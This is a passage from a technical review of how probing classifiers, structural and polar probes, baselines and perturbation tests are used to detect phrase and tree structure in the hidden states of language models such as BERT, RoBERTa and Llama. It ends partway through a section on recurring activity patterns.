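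Accuracy and selectivity can favor different layers, which complicates comparisons between them. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early non-transformer language model. Probes on its first layer predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately, but probes on its second layer were substantially more selective. They left open which layer represents parts of speech better. Word identity may be harder to read from the second layer, which would lower control accuracy there and raise selectivity even if both layers represented grammar equally well.

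Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. For phrases, this would mean shuffling labels among all the words that come third in their sentences, then among all the fourth words, and so on. A probe that relied only on position would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. All 50 probes at the study's main layers did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

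*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids the subtraction by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and a label at 0.99 takes about 0.014. The total also includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so memorising thousands of arbitrary labels takes many bits even if the probe predicts them accurately. According to the paper, this measure does not need the careful probe tuning that selectivity does.

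### A linear or a nonlinear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. It can use a property only if the hidden state encodes it along some direction. A nonlinear classifier, typically a small neural network, can combine features in more complex ways, so it is more likely to compute the phrase boundaries itself instead of reading them from the hidden state.

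Hewitt and Liang found evidence for both choices. On parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective. On a harder task, predicting which word depends on which, the neural networks were more accurate. Restricting them made them more selective at a small cost in accuracy, but dropout, the usual method of restraint, often did not help. (Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training.)

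A linear probe is the better default. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the model lacks the property than success is that the model encodes it, because the model may encode the property in a nonlinear form. A researcher who needs a nonlinear probe can report its control accuracy and its accuracy on an untrained model next to the main result.

### What an untrained model already provides

For the last baseline, the researcher trains the same probe on the hidden states of a model with random weights. Random layers still mix the vectors of neighbouring words, and the mixture depends on which words they are and where they stand, so a probe can learn a good deal from it. The probe's performance with random weights therefore cannot be attributed to anything a model learns in training.

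For their baseline, Arps and colleagues used a version of BERT with random layers but trained starting vectors, so it also reflects what BERT learned about single words in training. They tested four models from 2018 and 2019. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, gave the best results. Here are its accuracies next to the baseline accuracies, calculated from the differences they report.

| Task | RoBERTa | Control task | BERT with random layers |
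|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chunk labels | 95.9% | 79.0% | 68.6% |
| Detailed chunk labels | 90.7% | 76.5% | 52.0% |
| Lowest common ancestor | 84.4% | 24.5% | 57.9% |

The gap between the first and last columns is the best evidence here that training adds information about phrases. The comparison isn't quite fair because one model is RoBERTa and the other is BERT. Trained BERT reached 94.0% on the simple labels, 25.4 points above untrained BERT.

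The control figures for the chunk labels are high for a linear probe. Each probe received the states of all layers at once, more than 9,000 numbers per word, which gave it ample room to memorise. The control figure for common ancestors is much lower, but this does not make that result stronger, because its control task assigns a random label to each pair of words, and there are far more pairs than words to memorise.

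The common-ancestor task also has weaknesses. A probe that saw only the left word of each pair was right 66.5% of the time, and adding the second word raised accuracy by 18 points. A probe can also guess much of the answer from the distance between the words, because two words far apart usually have the whole sentence as their common ancestor. The probes were more accurate on distant pairs, which they recognised using the neurons that encode position. A probe given only the distance between the words would be a useful baseline.

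Among single layers, the middle ones gave the best results and the starting vectors the worst. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 56 probing studies reported where syntax was easiest to recover, and most of them also found it was in the middle layers. These studies usually describe the information as stronger there and do not claim that other layers lack it.

### Disturbing the meaning

Meaning can help a probe because words that are related in meaning often belong together grammatically. Arps and colleagues therefore created nonce sentences by replacing a third or two thirds of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical surroundings. One begins "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills". When two thirds of the words were replaced in both training and test sentences, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 90.2% on the simple labels, from 90.7% to 81.5% on the detailed labels,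 and from 84.4% to 73.7% on common ancestors. The model with random layers scored about 69% on the simple labels, close to its score on the original sentences.

Most of the performance therefore doesn't depend on the sentences making sense. The drop may have occurred because the probes used meaning, or because some of the altered sentences are ungrammatical ("did rejected"). Each replacement word has the same part of speech as the original, so a probe that relies on parts of speech would still do well on this test.

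The researchers also argue that the probes relied on different neurons once the text had lost its meaning. Only 20.7% of the top tenth of neurons for the original text were also in the top tenth for the most heavily altered text. This is weak evidence, because they also found that almost any 20 to 30% of the neurons was enough for full accuracy, so two probes may rely on different neurons for reasons unrelated to meaning.

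### From labels to whole trees

Classifiers can recover nesting if the labels include depth. For each pair of neighbouring words, Arps and colleagues predicted the type of the common ancestor and how much deeper in the tree it was than the previous pair's. (A third label handled phrases of one word.)

| Neighbouring words | Common ancestor | Depth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, children | noun phrase | 2 | |
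| children, found | sentence | 1 | −1 |
| found, an | verb phrase | 2 | +1 |
| an, old | noun phrase | 3 | +1 |
| old, map | noun phrase | 3 | 0 |

The lowest depth marks the main break, between "children" and "found". In the second part, the next lowest depth separates "found" from "an old map". Repeating this step rebuilds the tree.

The trees the probe built from RoBERTa had an F1 score of 82.6, against 51.4 for the model with random layers. (F1 combines the share of predicted constituents that are correct with the share of real ones that the probe finds.) With two thirds of the words replaced, the scores were 72.8 and 44.7. Retraining the probe on RoBERTa changed the trees little, with two runs matching each other at an F1 of 96.3. Trees from RoBERTa and another model, XLNet, matched at only 81.8, so the models seem to differ in what they encode. But the probes were trained on 38,000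 annotated sentences, so some of their accuracy may come from that training rather than from the models.

### Calibrating on languages with a known structure

Nobody knows the true structure inside a model trained on English, so when a probe fails, it is unclear whether the probe is bad or the structure is absent. An artificial language helps to separate these cases. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote grammars in which each symbol expands into two or three lower ones. In one, the top symbol can become "20 21", "20" can become "16 16", and so on through five levels of symbols to the tokens 1, 2 and 3. The strings are often hundreds of tokens long. Because there are only three different tokens, a single token reveals very little about the phrases around it, so a probe has far fewer of the word-level clues that English provides.

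They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on such strings and nothing else. The models learned to produce strings that almost always obeyed the grammar, and the variety of these strings ruled out simple memorising. The researchers then trained a probe to name, for every token, the symbol above it at each level. The prediction for position *i* was

G_i = Σ_r Σ_k w_{r,i→k} · f_r(E_k),

where E_k is the final-layer hidden state at position *k*, each f_r is a linear function, and the weight w depends only on the two positions. The probe could gather information from the whole string but remained linear in the hidden states. It used 16 such functions. The table shows its accuracy on the hardest of the main grammars, for a GPT model with a modern way of encoding position, for DeBERTa (a relative of BERT) and for a GPT model with random weights.

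| Level | GPT | DeBERTa | Random GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the tokens | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| Second | 97.7% | 99.6% | 49.9% |
| Third | 95.2% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| Fourth | 93.3% | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| Just below the top | 94.2% | 77.5% | 68.6% |

The probe can evidently recover deep nesting from a model that has learned it. Every such table needs an untrained baseline, shown here in the last column, because a probe can score well even on random weights. On an easier grammar, the probe scored 92.8% at the highest level with random weights and 100% with the trained model. The phrases at that level are so long that a token's position probably reveals most of the answer.

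A probe that reads the whole string cannot show where the model stores the information. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore gave the probe only the state at a phrase's last token, or that state and its immediate neighbours. The restricted probe identified the phrase's symbol accurately in the GPT models, as expected of left-to-right models, but it was not accurate for the larger phrases in DeBERTa.

They also analyzed attention between tokens, subtracting the average for each distance to remove any general preference for nearby tokens. The remaining attention was strongest from the end of one phrase to the nearest earlier phrase ends. They conclude that the models work much like a standard parsing algorithm, which stores results for short stretches and combines them into longer ones. The pattern fits that account, though they did not intervene to test it. The probe alone cannot establish it, because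 two weakened models, whose attention could depend only on position, scored 93.9% and 93.5% at the highest level, almost the same as the full model's 94.2%.

The calibration is limited because Allen-Zhu and Li chose grammars with neat, regular layers and do not claim that their results hold for every grammar. English is also a different kind of problem. A grammar derived from the Penn Treebank produces strings averaging 28 tokens, and a model with only about 100,000 parameters can learn it. Allen-Zhu and Li's result shows that transformers can form deep nested units when the data require them, but not whether models trained on English do.

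A full calibration also needs languages without deep structure, to measure how often a probe detects such structure anyway. Tree-grams, a new kind of model, could generate them. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built these models in *What's in a Tree?* to predict the next token by merging the preceding ones step by step in a tree. The researcher sets how many preceding tokens the model uses, up to 32 in their experiments. After training on simple stories, a tree-gram can generate text in which each token depends only on that many preceding tokens. If the limit is two, the text contains no long-range dependencies for a transformer to learn. If a probe still detected deep phrases in a transformer trained on this text, that would be a false positive. Das and colleagues used their generated text for other purposes, such as choosing learning rates, so this would be a new application.

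In their results, seven differently shaped trees predicted text almost equally well, and when a model could select among shapes, the shapes it selected most often depended on the random seed. A tree-shaped model can therefore predict a text well even if the text doesn't have that tree structure. The hidden units of a tree-gram also have no grammatical labels, so a tree-gram is a better source of negative examples than of correct answers.

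### Where the evidence stands in 2026

Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 studies with 3,074 results, and fitted a statistical model to 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies of 113 languages. Scores for hierarchical structure were below average, while scores for simpler properties, such as parts of speech and other lexical properties, were above it. These scores measure behaviour, such as whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one.

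The probing studies show no such difference, with researchers reporting success about as often for hierarchical structure as for other phenomena. The category is broad and the studies vary, but the mismatch suggests that a successful probe is a poor guide to how well a model handles what the probe finds. The number of probing studies on BERT-like models in the review also fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique by Yonatan Belinkov.

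Newer work has also found chunk information, even in a single vector for a whole sentence. In *Blackbird Language Matrices*, Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) created language puzzles in which seven sentences follow a pattern and the solver chooses the eighth. For their chunk experiment, they used single sentences from these puzzles, each with a pattern of phrases. For example, "The computer with the program is broken" has a singular noun phrase, a singular prepositional phrase and a singular verb phrase.

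One study averaged the token vectors from Electra, a BERT-like model from 2020, and trained a small network to compress the 768-number average into five numbers and expand it again. The output had to resemble another sentence with the same phrase pattern more than it resembled seven sentences with different patterns. On ten datasets in English, French, Italian and Romanian, the network chose the right sentence with F1 scores from 0.896 to 0.975, where guessing would give about 0.125. Changing one of the five numbers for French sentences made the network confuse patterns that differed only in whether the second prepositional phrase was singular or plural. This intervention shows what information the small network uses, but not whether Electra uses the same information.

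The result is impressive given the five-number limit, but the sentences come from templates, and much of the pattern can be inferred from individual words. Counting "with" and "of" gives the number of prepositional phrases, and "is" or "are" shows whether the subject is singular or plural. An average of word vectors preserves these clues without any grouping. Running the same test on an untrained Electra, or on the starting vectors alone, would show how much of the result these clues explain. The patterns are also flat. In the pattern for "the computer with the program of the experiment", two prepositional phrases appear in a row, although "of the experiment" belongs inside the phrase about the program.

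## Recovering nested structure from distances between words

A structural probe tests for a sentence's whole syntax tree at once, whereas chunk labels describe one word or one pair of words at a time. The probe is a linear map trained so that distances between the transformed word vectors match distances between the words in the tree. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the method, and researchers still use it on much newer models.

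### Distance in a tree

The probe works with dependency trees, in which each word links to the word it depends on. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Chef" and "was" are one link apart. "Store" comes right before "was" but is four links away from it, because the path runs through "to", "ran" and "chef". The tree reflects that the chef, not the store, was out of food.

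A full list of these distances determines the tree, since the pairs at distance 1 are its links. If a model's hidden states encode the distances, they also encode the tree.

### From hidden states to distances

The researcher takes the hidden states of all the words in a sentence at one layer, averaging the vectors of words that the tokenizer has split. For each pair of words, the probe computes

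d_B(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²,

where h_i and h_j are the two hidden states and B is a matrix. In other words, it subtracts one state from the other, multiplies the difference by B, squares each number in the result and adds up the squares. B is the only part of the probe that training changes. Hidden states also contain information about meaning, spelling and much else, and B can discard whatever has nothing to do with the tree.

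Training looks for the B that minimises

Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j) |,

where d_T is the tree distance according to human annotators and |s| is the number of words in sentence *s*. If two words are four links apart and the probe gives 3.1, the pair adds 0.9 to the inner sum. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones and left the reason open. A possible reason is geometric. Suppose three words all depend on the same verb, so that each is one link from the verb and two links from each of the others. For ordinary distances to match these counts, every two of the three words would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible. Squared distances can match them if the three links run at right angles to each other, because Pythagoras'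 theorem then gives 1 + 1 = 2 for each pair. Squared distances can fit any tree exactly in this way if each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

The hidden states had 768 or 1,024 dimensions, but the probe needed far fewer. Increasing the number of dimensions that B projected them onto stopped improving results somewhere between 64 and 128.

### From distances to a tree and a score

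The predicted distances are rarely whole numbers, so the researcher can't just pick out the pairs at distance 1. Instead, an algorithm builds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. It goes through the pairs from closest to farthest and links each pair unless doing so would close a loop.

The usual score, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), is the share of annotated links that appear in this tree. Hewitt and Manning also measured how well the predicted distances from each word ranked the other words from near to far. This measure covers all pairs of words, including those far apart in the tree.

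Distances do not show which of two linked words depends on the other, so the researchers trained a second probe to make ‖Bh_i‖² equal each word's depth, the number of links between it and the top of the tree. In a linked pair, the deeper word is the dependent.

### A sentence where word order is enough

In "new plans gave hope", "new" depends on "plans", and "plans" and "hope" both depend on "gave". The tree is a chain in word order, so any two words are as far apart in the tree as they are in the sentence. "New" and "hope", for example, are three links and three positions apart.

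A probe can match these distances without any information about grammar. Suppose the hidden states contained only positions, written as (0, 0, 0) for the first word, (1, 0, 0) for the second, (1, 1, 0) for the third and (1, 1, 1) for the fourth. The squared distance between the first and last words would be 3, and the squared distances for all the other pairs would match too. The probe would get a UUAS of 100% and a perfect ranking from position alone. Testing more sentences of this form would not make the result more informative.

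### A sentence where word order misleads

The two kinds of distance differ in "The mouse by the cat moves." The links in the table follow Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, and the last column gives invented distances for an imperfect probe. All unlisted pairs are more than 1.5 apart under this probe.

| Pair | Links apart | Words apart | Probe's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
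| the, mouse | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| the, cat | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| by, cat | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| cat, moves | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| mouse, moves | 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| mouse, cat | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

A probe that uses only word positions links each word to the next. It gets "the mouse" and "the cat" right but misses the other three links, so it scores 40%. One of its errors is linking "moves" to "cat", where a perfect structural probe would link it to "mouse", four words away.

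With the imperfect probe's distances, the algorithm accepts the first five pairs in the table. These connect all six words, so it stops before reaching the link between "mouse" and "cat", and the verb ends up attached to both nouns. The tree contains four of the five annotated links, which gives a fairly high UUAS of 80%, but it no longer shows that the cat belongs to the description of the mouse.

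The annotation scheme also affects the baseline. In the older Stanford scheme, which Hewitt and Manning used, "by" depends on "mouse" and "cat" depends on "by". Since "mouse" and "by" are neighbours, the position-only probe would now score 60% on the same sentence. A position-only score from one treebank therefore can't serve as the baseline for another.

### The first results

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank.

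| Source of the distances | UUAS |
|---|---|
| Word order alone | 48.9% |
| ELMo's starting vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% |
| The same vectors after a layer with random weights | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

Word order alone does so well because almost half of the links in this treebank join neighbouring words. The best baseline is the random layer, and most of its trees were chains with a few simple deviations. BERT-large's 82.5% is about 23 points above this baseline, which has no trained processing of context. The gain is substantial, but a single average doesn't show whether it comes from short or long links.

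### What a dependency tree says about constituents

The probe recovers links between words, and these links form a dependency tree in which each word and everything below it make up a group. In "the mouse by the cat moves", the group headed by "cat" is "by the cat". It is part of "the mouse by the cat", which is part of the whole sentence. These groups are nested constituents, so a correct tree with correct directions is evidence of hierarchical structure.

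An undirected dependency tree is compatible with different groupings of the same words. Cutting the link between "children" and "found" in "The children found an old map" leaves "the children" and "found an old map". Cutting the link between "found" and "map" leaves "the children found" and "an old map". The tree doesn't show that "found an old map" is a constituent in phrase structure grammar and "the children found" is not. Adding directions to the links doesn't identify this verb phrase either, because it isn't a unit in dependency grammar.

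Dependency trees leave out some nesting. In "second blue ball", both "second" and "blue" depend on "ball", whether the phrase is flat or contains the inner group [blue ball]. A structural probe trained on dependency trees would have the same target in both cases, so even a score of 100% would not show that the model represents the inner group. Testing for such groups requires constituent trees, like those that Arps and colleagues rebuilt from depth labels.

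### Adding the type and direction of a link

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same undirected tree, so a structural probe cannot show which animal does the chasing. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) presents a polar probe that also uses the direction from one word's vector to another's. The probe uses distance to detect whether two words are linked and direction to identify the kind of link.

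For each linked pair, the probe computes the arrow B(h_i − h_j). Training adds a second loss, which compares the arrows of different links two at a time:

L_A = average of (cos(arrow, arrow′) − *m*)²,

where *m* is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 if they do not. This pushes all subject links to point the same way, and subject and object links to stand at right angles. The total loss is the structural loss plus 10 times L_A.

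To identify a new link's type, the researcher averages the training arrows of each type and picks the type whose average has the largest absolute cosine with the new arrow. The sign of that cosine shows which word is the head. Suppose that the average subject arrow is (1, 0), the average object arrow is (0, 1), and the arrow for "mouse" minus "moves" is (−0.9, 0.2). Its cosine is −0.98 with the subject arrow and 0.22 with the object arrow. The link is therefore a subject link, and the negative sign means that the second word, "moves", is the head.

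On layer 16 of the models, the angles separated links of the same type from links of different types with a score of 95%, where guessing gives 50%. The structural probe scored 74% and the raw hidden states 80%. The raw states' high score may come partly from lexical shortcuts. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that words of the same class lie close together, which partly reveals the type of link. A link between "the" and a noun, for example, is almost certainly a determiner link.

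A stricter measure counts a link only if the probe also gets its type and direction right. By this measure, the polar probe scored 70.2% on BERT-large, 60.6% on Mistral 7B and 62.9% on Llama 2 7B. The polar probe found about as many links as the structural probe, so the angles add information about links but don't help it find more.

BERT's advantage over two much larger models probably has to do with reading direction. In "He is one of the best.", "the" and "best" are one link apart, but if "dancers" follows, both words depend on it and are two links apart. A left-to-right model's representations of the two words can't depend on what follows, so any probe must give them the same distance in both sentences, which is wrong in at least one. The recovered tree may still be correct if the correct links remain the shortest.

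### Controlled sentences

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined the variation that average scores hide. They trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large, using about 12,000 sentences of English web text. They then tested the probes on other web sentences and on 80,000 sentences generated from three templates, each with up to three levels of nesting.

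| Template | Example with two levels |
|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves |

Adverbs in simple sentences, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", increase the distance between subject and verb without adding another noun. The only measurement on the generated sentences was whether the predicted tree linked the subject to its verb.

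Distance between a subject and its verb lowered accuracy the most. In the sentences with adverbs, accuracy dropped by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the subject was only three words from its verb. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's, perhaps because learning link types makes a probe rely less on how close words are.

In the web sentences, accuracy also fell as the head of the link lay deeper in the tree. At depth 10, the probes did no better than distances computed directly from the hidden states, without a trained map. To separate the effect of depth from that of the distance between words, Diego-Simón and colleagues looked at the innermost subject and verb of centre-embedded sentences, such as "fox" and "protects", which are always adjacent. Accuracy still fell with each level of nesting.

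Word position alone can't explain that decline, because linking each word to the next would get "fox" and "protects" right at any depth. But because that simple rule works, these pairs are a poor test of whether a probe has found structure. The raw hidden states did as well on them as the trained probes, which the researchers attributed to the two words being adjacent.

Within a single centre-embedded sentence, however, the probes found the deeper, inner links more often than the outer ones, because the outer subject and verb are so far apart. In right-branching sentences, where each subject is equally close to its verb, accuracy fell with depth but partly recovered at the deepest level.

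### Interference from other nouns

The polar probe often failed on sentences with just one prepositional phrase. In sentences like "the mouse by the cat moves", it tended to attach the verb to both nouns, as in the example with invented distances above, and it produced more wrong trees than correct ones. The results were worse with more prepositional phrases and with verbs that didn't agree with their subjects, as in "the mouse by the cat move". The problem was milder in BERT-large, where the states of both nouns can include information about the verb.

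The probe did better when the two nouns differed in number than when they matched. In "the mouse by the cats moves", the verb form alone identifies the subject, because "moves" fits "mouse" but not "cats". Sentences in which both nouns fit the verb are therefore a better test of structure.

An early post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, was more hopeful. It showed four sentences in which a singular subject stayed close to its verb in BERT-large despite several plural nouns in between. Those nouns all differed from the subject in number, which is the easier condition. The verb form can't be the whole explanation, though, because the result was largely the same with a plural verb. The post also notes that the trees were wrong in other places.

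### Predictable words and the remaining advantage

Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy depended little on how predictable the words were. They measured the surprisal of both words in each link, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word. Surprisal had little or no effect on accuracy in the web sentences. In the generated sentences, accuracy rose slightly with the surprisal of the head and fell slightly with that of the dependent. When they trained a classifier to predict which links the polar probe would find, distance and depth were by far the most useful features.

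Even so, the trained probes found links more accurately overall than the raw hidden states did, and far more accurately than a baseline that used the distance in words plus a little random noise. The probes recover some information about syntax, but not reliably in the long and deeply nested cases that best distinguish a tree from a linear sequence of words.

It is unclear whether the poor accuracy on long links comes from the probes or the models. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, so a probe can lower its loss substantially by favouring short links. The models might also encode trees in a form that no linear map can read, or might not encode them fully. Training a probe on sentences with many long links would help to distinguish these explanations. If its accuracy on new long links rose sharply, the information was already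 in the hidden states. If it did not, one of the other two explanations would become more likely.

### Accuracy for each kind of link

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, August 2026) shows that the effect of distance depends heavily on the grammatical relation. Vigneaux and colleagues trained structural probes on BERT-base, DeBERTa-v3, ModernBERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J 6B and scored each of 42 relations separately. UUAS at each model's best layer ranged from 76.2% for ModernBERT to 81.5% for BERT-base. GPT-J, by far the largest of the five, reached 78.3%, so size brought no advantage here.

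In all five models, average accuracy dropped steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. Results were best for relations in nearly fixed expressions and for passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was eaten". They were among the worst for links to adverbial clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven".

For clauses that complete a verb, such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies", however, accuracy in BERT-base barely changed with distance. These links span distances as long as those of adverbial clauses, and one in ten covers 17 words or more. A probe that relied only on closeness would miss almost all the long ones. The steady accuracy is some of the best evidence that structural probes find more than word order, although they may also have learned that verbs like "say" and "think" usually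 link to another verb.

The other factor is the variety of words that can head a relation. Vigneaux and colleagues measured it with a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z(x, y) p(y),

where p(x) is how often the word *x* heads the relation and Z is the similarity between two words, from 0 to 1. Suppose a relation has two heads, each occurring half the time. If they have nothing in common, the inner sum is 0.5 for each and H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, the inner sum is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and H is only 0.15 bits. Two similar heads count as little more than one.

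For BERT-base, the researchers fitted this equation to the accuracies of the 42 relations:

accuracy = 1.045 − 0.082 · H − 0.252 · (mean log distance) + 0.163 · (spread of log distance).

The equation accounts for 74% of the variation between relations. With natural logarithms, doubling all the distances in a relation lowers its predicted accuracy by about 17 points, and each additional bit of head entropy lowers it by about 8 points. The other models gave similar equations. The variety of the dependents had no comparable effect.

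Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of entropy as a limit on abstraction, because a fully abstract subject relation should look the same whatever the verb. The result fits that interpretation, but it could equally reflect a limit of the probe, which has to use one linear map for every verb in the language. They also trained only one probe per layer, so we don't know how much the scores for rarer relations would change in a second run.

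The control was a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words. The probe's UUAS on this model never exceeded 9.3%, which shows that the probe can't build trees merely from which words occur together. The result doesn't rule out that the probe uses position cues, because word order alone gives 48.9% on the same treebank with the same annotation scheme. The shuffled model's hidden states evidently contain too little usable information about word order to reach even that score.

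### Holding the tree distance constant

If a probe's distance reflected only the dependency tree, two words one link apart should be about equally close in every type of clause. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested this on 13 left-to-right models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They compared 1,000 sets of three questions such as these:

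- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The pronoun is one link from the last verb in all three questions. In most layers of every model, the probe placed the two words closer together in the "think" question than in the "see" question, and farthest apart in the "expect" question. The differences were typically 5 to 20% of the distance.

The two words are adjacent in both the "see" and "think" questions, so distance in words cannot explain why "he" and "ate" are closer than "him" and "eat". Chen and Chin explain the difference with a theory in which sentences are built in stages called phases, and words that complete a phase together are more tightly bound. A simpler possibility is that "he ate", unlike "him eat", looks like an ordinary subject and verb, and the probe was trained on thousands of those. In the "expect" question, the extra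 word "to" could account for the greater distance.

To rule out such surface differences, the researchers kept the question unchanged and replaced the model's internal state for the first verb with its state for a verb of another type. The theory predicts that this should change the distance between "what" and the pronoun in one direction and the distance between the pronoun and the last verb in the other. Both distances changed as predicted in 8 of the 13 models. This result moderately supports the idea that the distances reflect clause structure as well as dependency links, and offers weaker support for phases in particular.

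### What to report besides the average

Reporting only a UUAS leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the result. For example, an invented test set has 1,000 links, of which 600 join neighbouring words, 250 span two or three words and 150 span four or more.

| | Neighbours | 2–3 words | 4 or more words | UUAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Probe A | 98% | 64% | 38% | 80.5% |
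| Probe B | 85% | 76% | 70% | 80.5% |

The two probes have the same average score, but B gives much better evidence of a tree. Its lower score on neighbours even counts in its favour if the errors come from leaving room for longer links. Reporting selectivity would not reveal the difference, because word order does not help a probe predict the arbitrary labels of a control task.

The baseline should use the same sentences and annotation scheme as the probe's score, and every column should include the baseline's accuracy. No probe can beat the baseline on links between neighbouring words, so the evidence for structure has to come from the other columns.

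The researcher should treat accuracy by depth the same way, but compare links at different depths only when they span the same number of words. Deep links in ordinary text may be longer or shorter than shallow ones, so a plain table of accuracy by depth mixes the effects of depth and length. Where ordinary text has too few comparable links, the researcher should use generated sentences. Links between a subject and verb with another noun in between should have a separate row, split by whether that noun also agrees with the verb.

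## Finding chunks without annotated sentence trees

A probe trained on syntax trees can find only the kind of structure that linguists marked in those trees, so it misses units such as "in the middle of the". Other methods look for signs of grouping in how the model's activity changes from word to word or from sentence to sentence.

### Swapping phrases

If a model represents "an old map" as a unit, moving the whole phrase should change the hidden states less than moving an equally long string that crosses phrase boundaries. *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (Alleman, Mamou and colleagues, 2021) tested this on BERT and four related models. The table shows the two kinds of swap for "The children found an old map in the attic".

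| Swap | Strings exchanged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases | the children, an old map | An old map found the children in the attic |
| Control | children found, map in the | The map in the an old children found attic |

Both swaps exchange two words for three. The researchers took their phrases from the Penn Treebank and used only those with no smaller phrase inside. The method therefore still relies on trees to choose the strings, but it doesn't train a probe to reproduce the trees. A researcher could choose strings by frequency instead.

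To measure the disturbance, Alleman and colleagues ran the original and the altered sentence through the model. They put the altered sentence's hidden states back in the original word order, so that they could compare each word with itself. They also rescaled every dimension to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the treebank. The distortion at a layer is

D = ‖Z − Z′‖ / √(T · d),

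where Z holds the original states, Z′ holds the reordered states from the altered sentence, T is the number of words and d is the number of dimensions. The numerator is the square root of the sum of all squared differences. For example, suppose a sentence has two words with two numbers each, and the four differences are 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 0.4, so D = √(0.4/4) = 0.32. Two unrelated sets of states would give about 1.41.

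In BERT, swapping phrases caused less distortion than the control swaps, even in the states of words that had not moved. In untrained models, the distortion was the same at every layer and for every kind of swap, so the difference comes from training.

The researchers show the size of this effect only in a graph, but they give numbers for a finer test in which they swapped two neighbouring words. The two words either belonged to the same phrase, like "old map", or stood on either side of a phrase boundary, like "found an". The table gives the extra distortion in BERT from swapping across a boundary.

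| Layer | Extra distortion | After allowing for co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 12 | 0.042 | 0.031 |

The last column controls for the general tendency of words in the same phrase to occur together. With this control, the effect is indistinguishable from zero in the starting vectors and layer 1, but clear from layer 2 onwards. It is still small, at about 2% of the distortion between unrelated states at layer 12, partly because the measure averages over the whole sentence and most of the words stay where they were.

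Distortion also grew with the number of phrase boundaries between the two words, especially in later layers. This result bears on nesting because more than two boundaries can fall between neighbouring words only if phrases sit inside one another. Changes in attention explained only part of the effect.

The main weakness is that "An old map found the children in the attic" is odd but grammatical, while the control sentence is a jumble. A model that had learned only which kinds of word follow each other would also react more strongly to "the an old". The co-occurrence control doesn't solve this, because it covers only the two swapped words and not their new neighbours. The result fits grouping, but a model could produce much of it from these word-to-word patterns alone.

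When the test is run on a left-to-right model, it should leave out the words before the first swapped one. The model's states for those words cannot change, so including them would make swaps near the end of a sentence look harmless.

### Recurring patterns of activity

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, use the word "chunk" for something else, a pattern of activity to which a network often returns. They choose a set C of neurons, which here means individual numbers in the hidden state, and compute their average activity m_C over many occurrences. A new state h matches the pattern if

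‖h_C − m_C‖² / d ≤ Δ,

where d is the total number of neurons and Δ is the deviation allowed. Nothing in this definition refers to neighbouring words. A pattern could correspond to a comma, to the word "cheese" or to the end of a phrase, so "activity pattern" is a safer name for it here.

Wu and colleagues extract these patterns in three ways.

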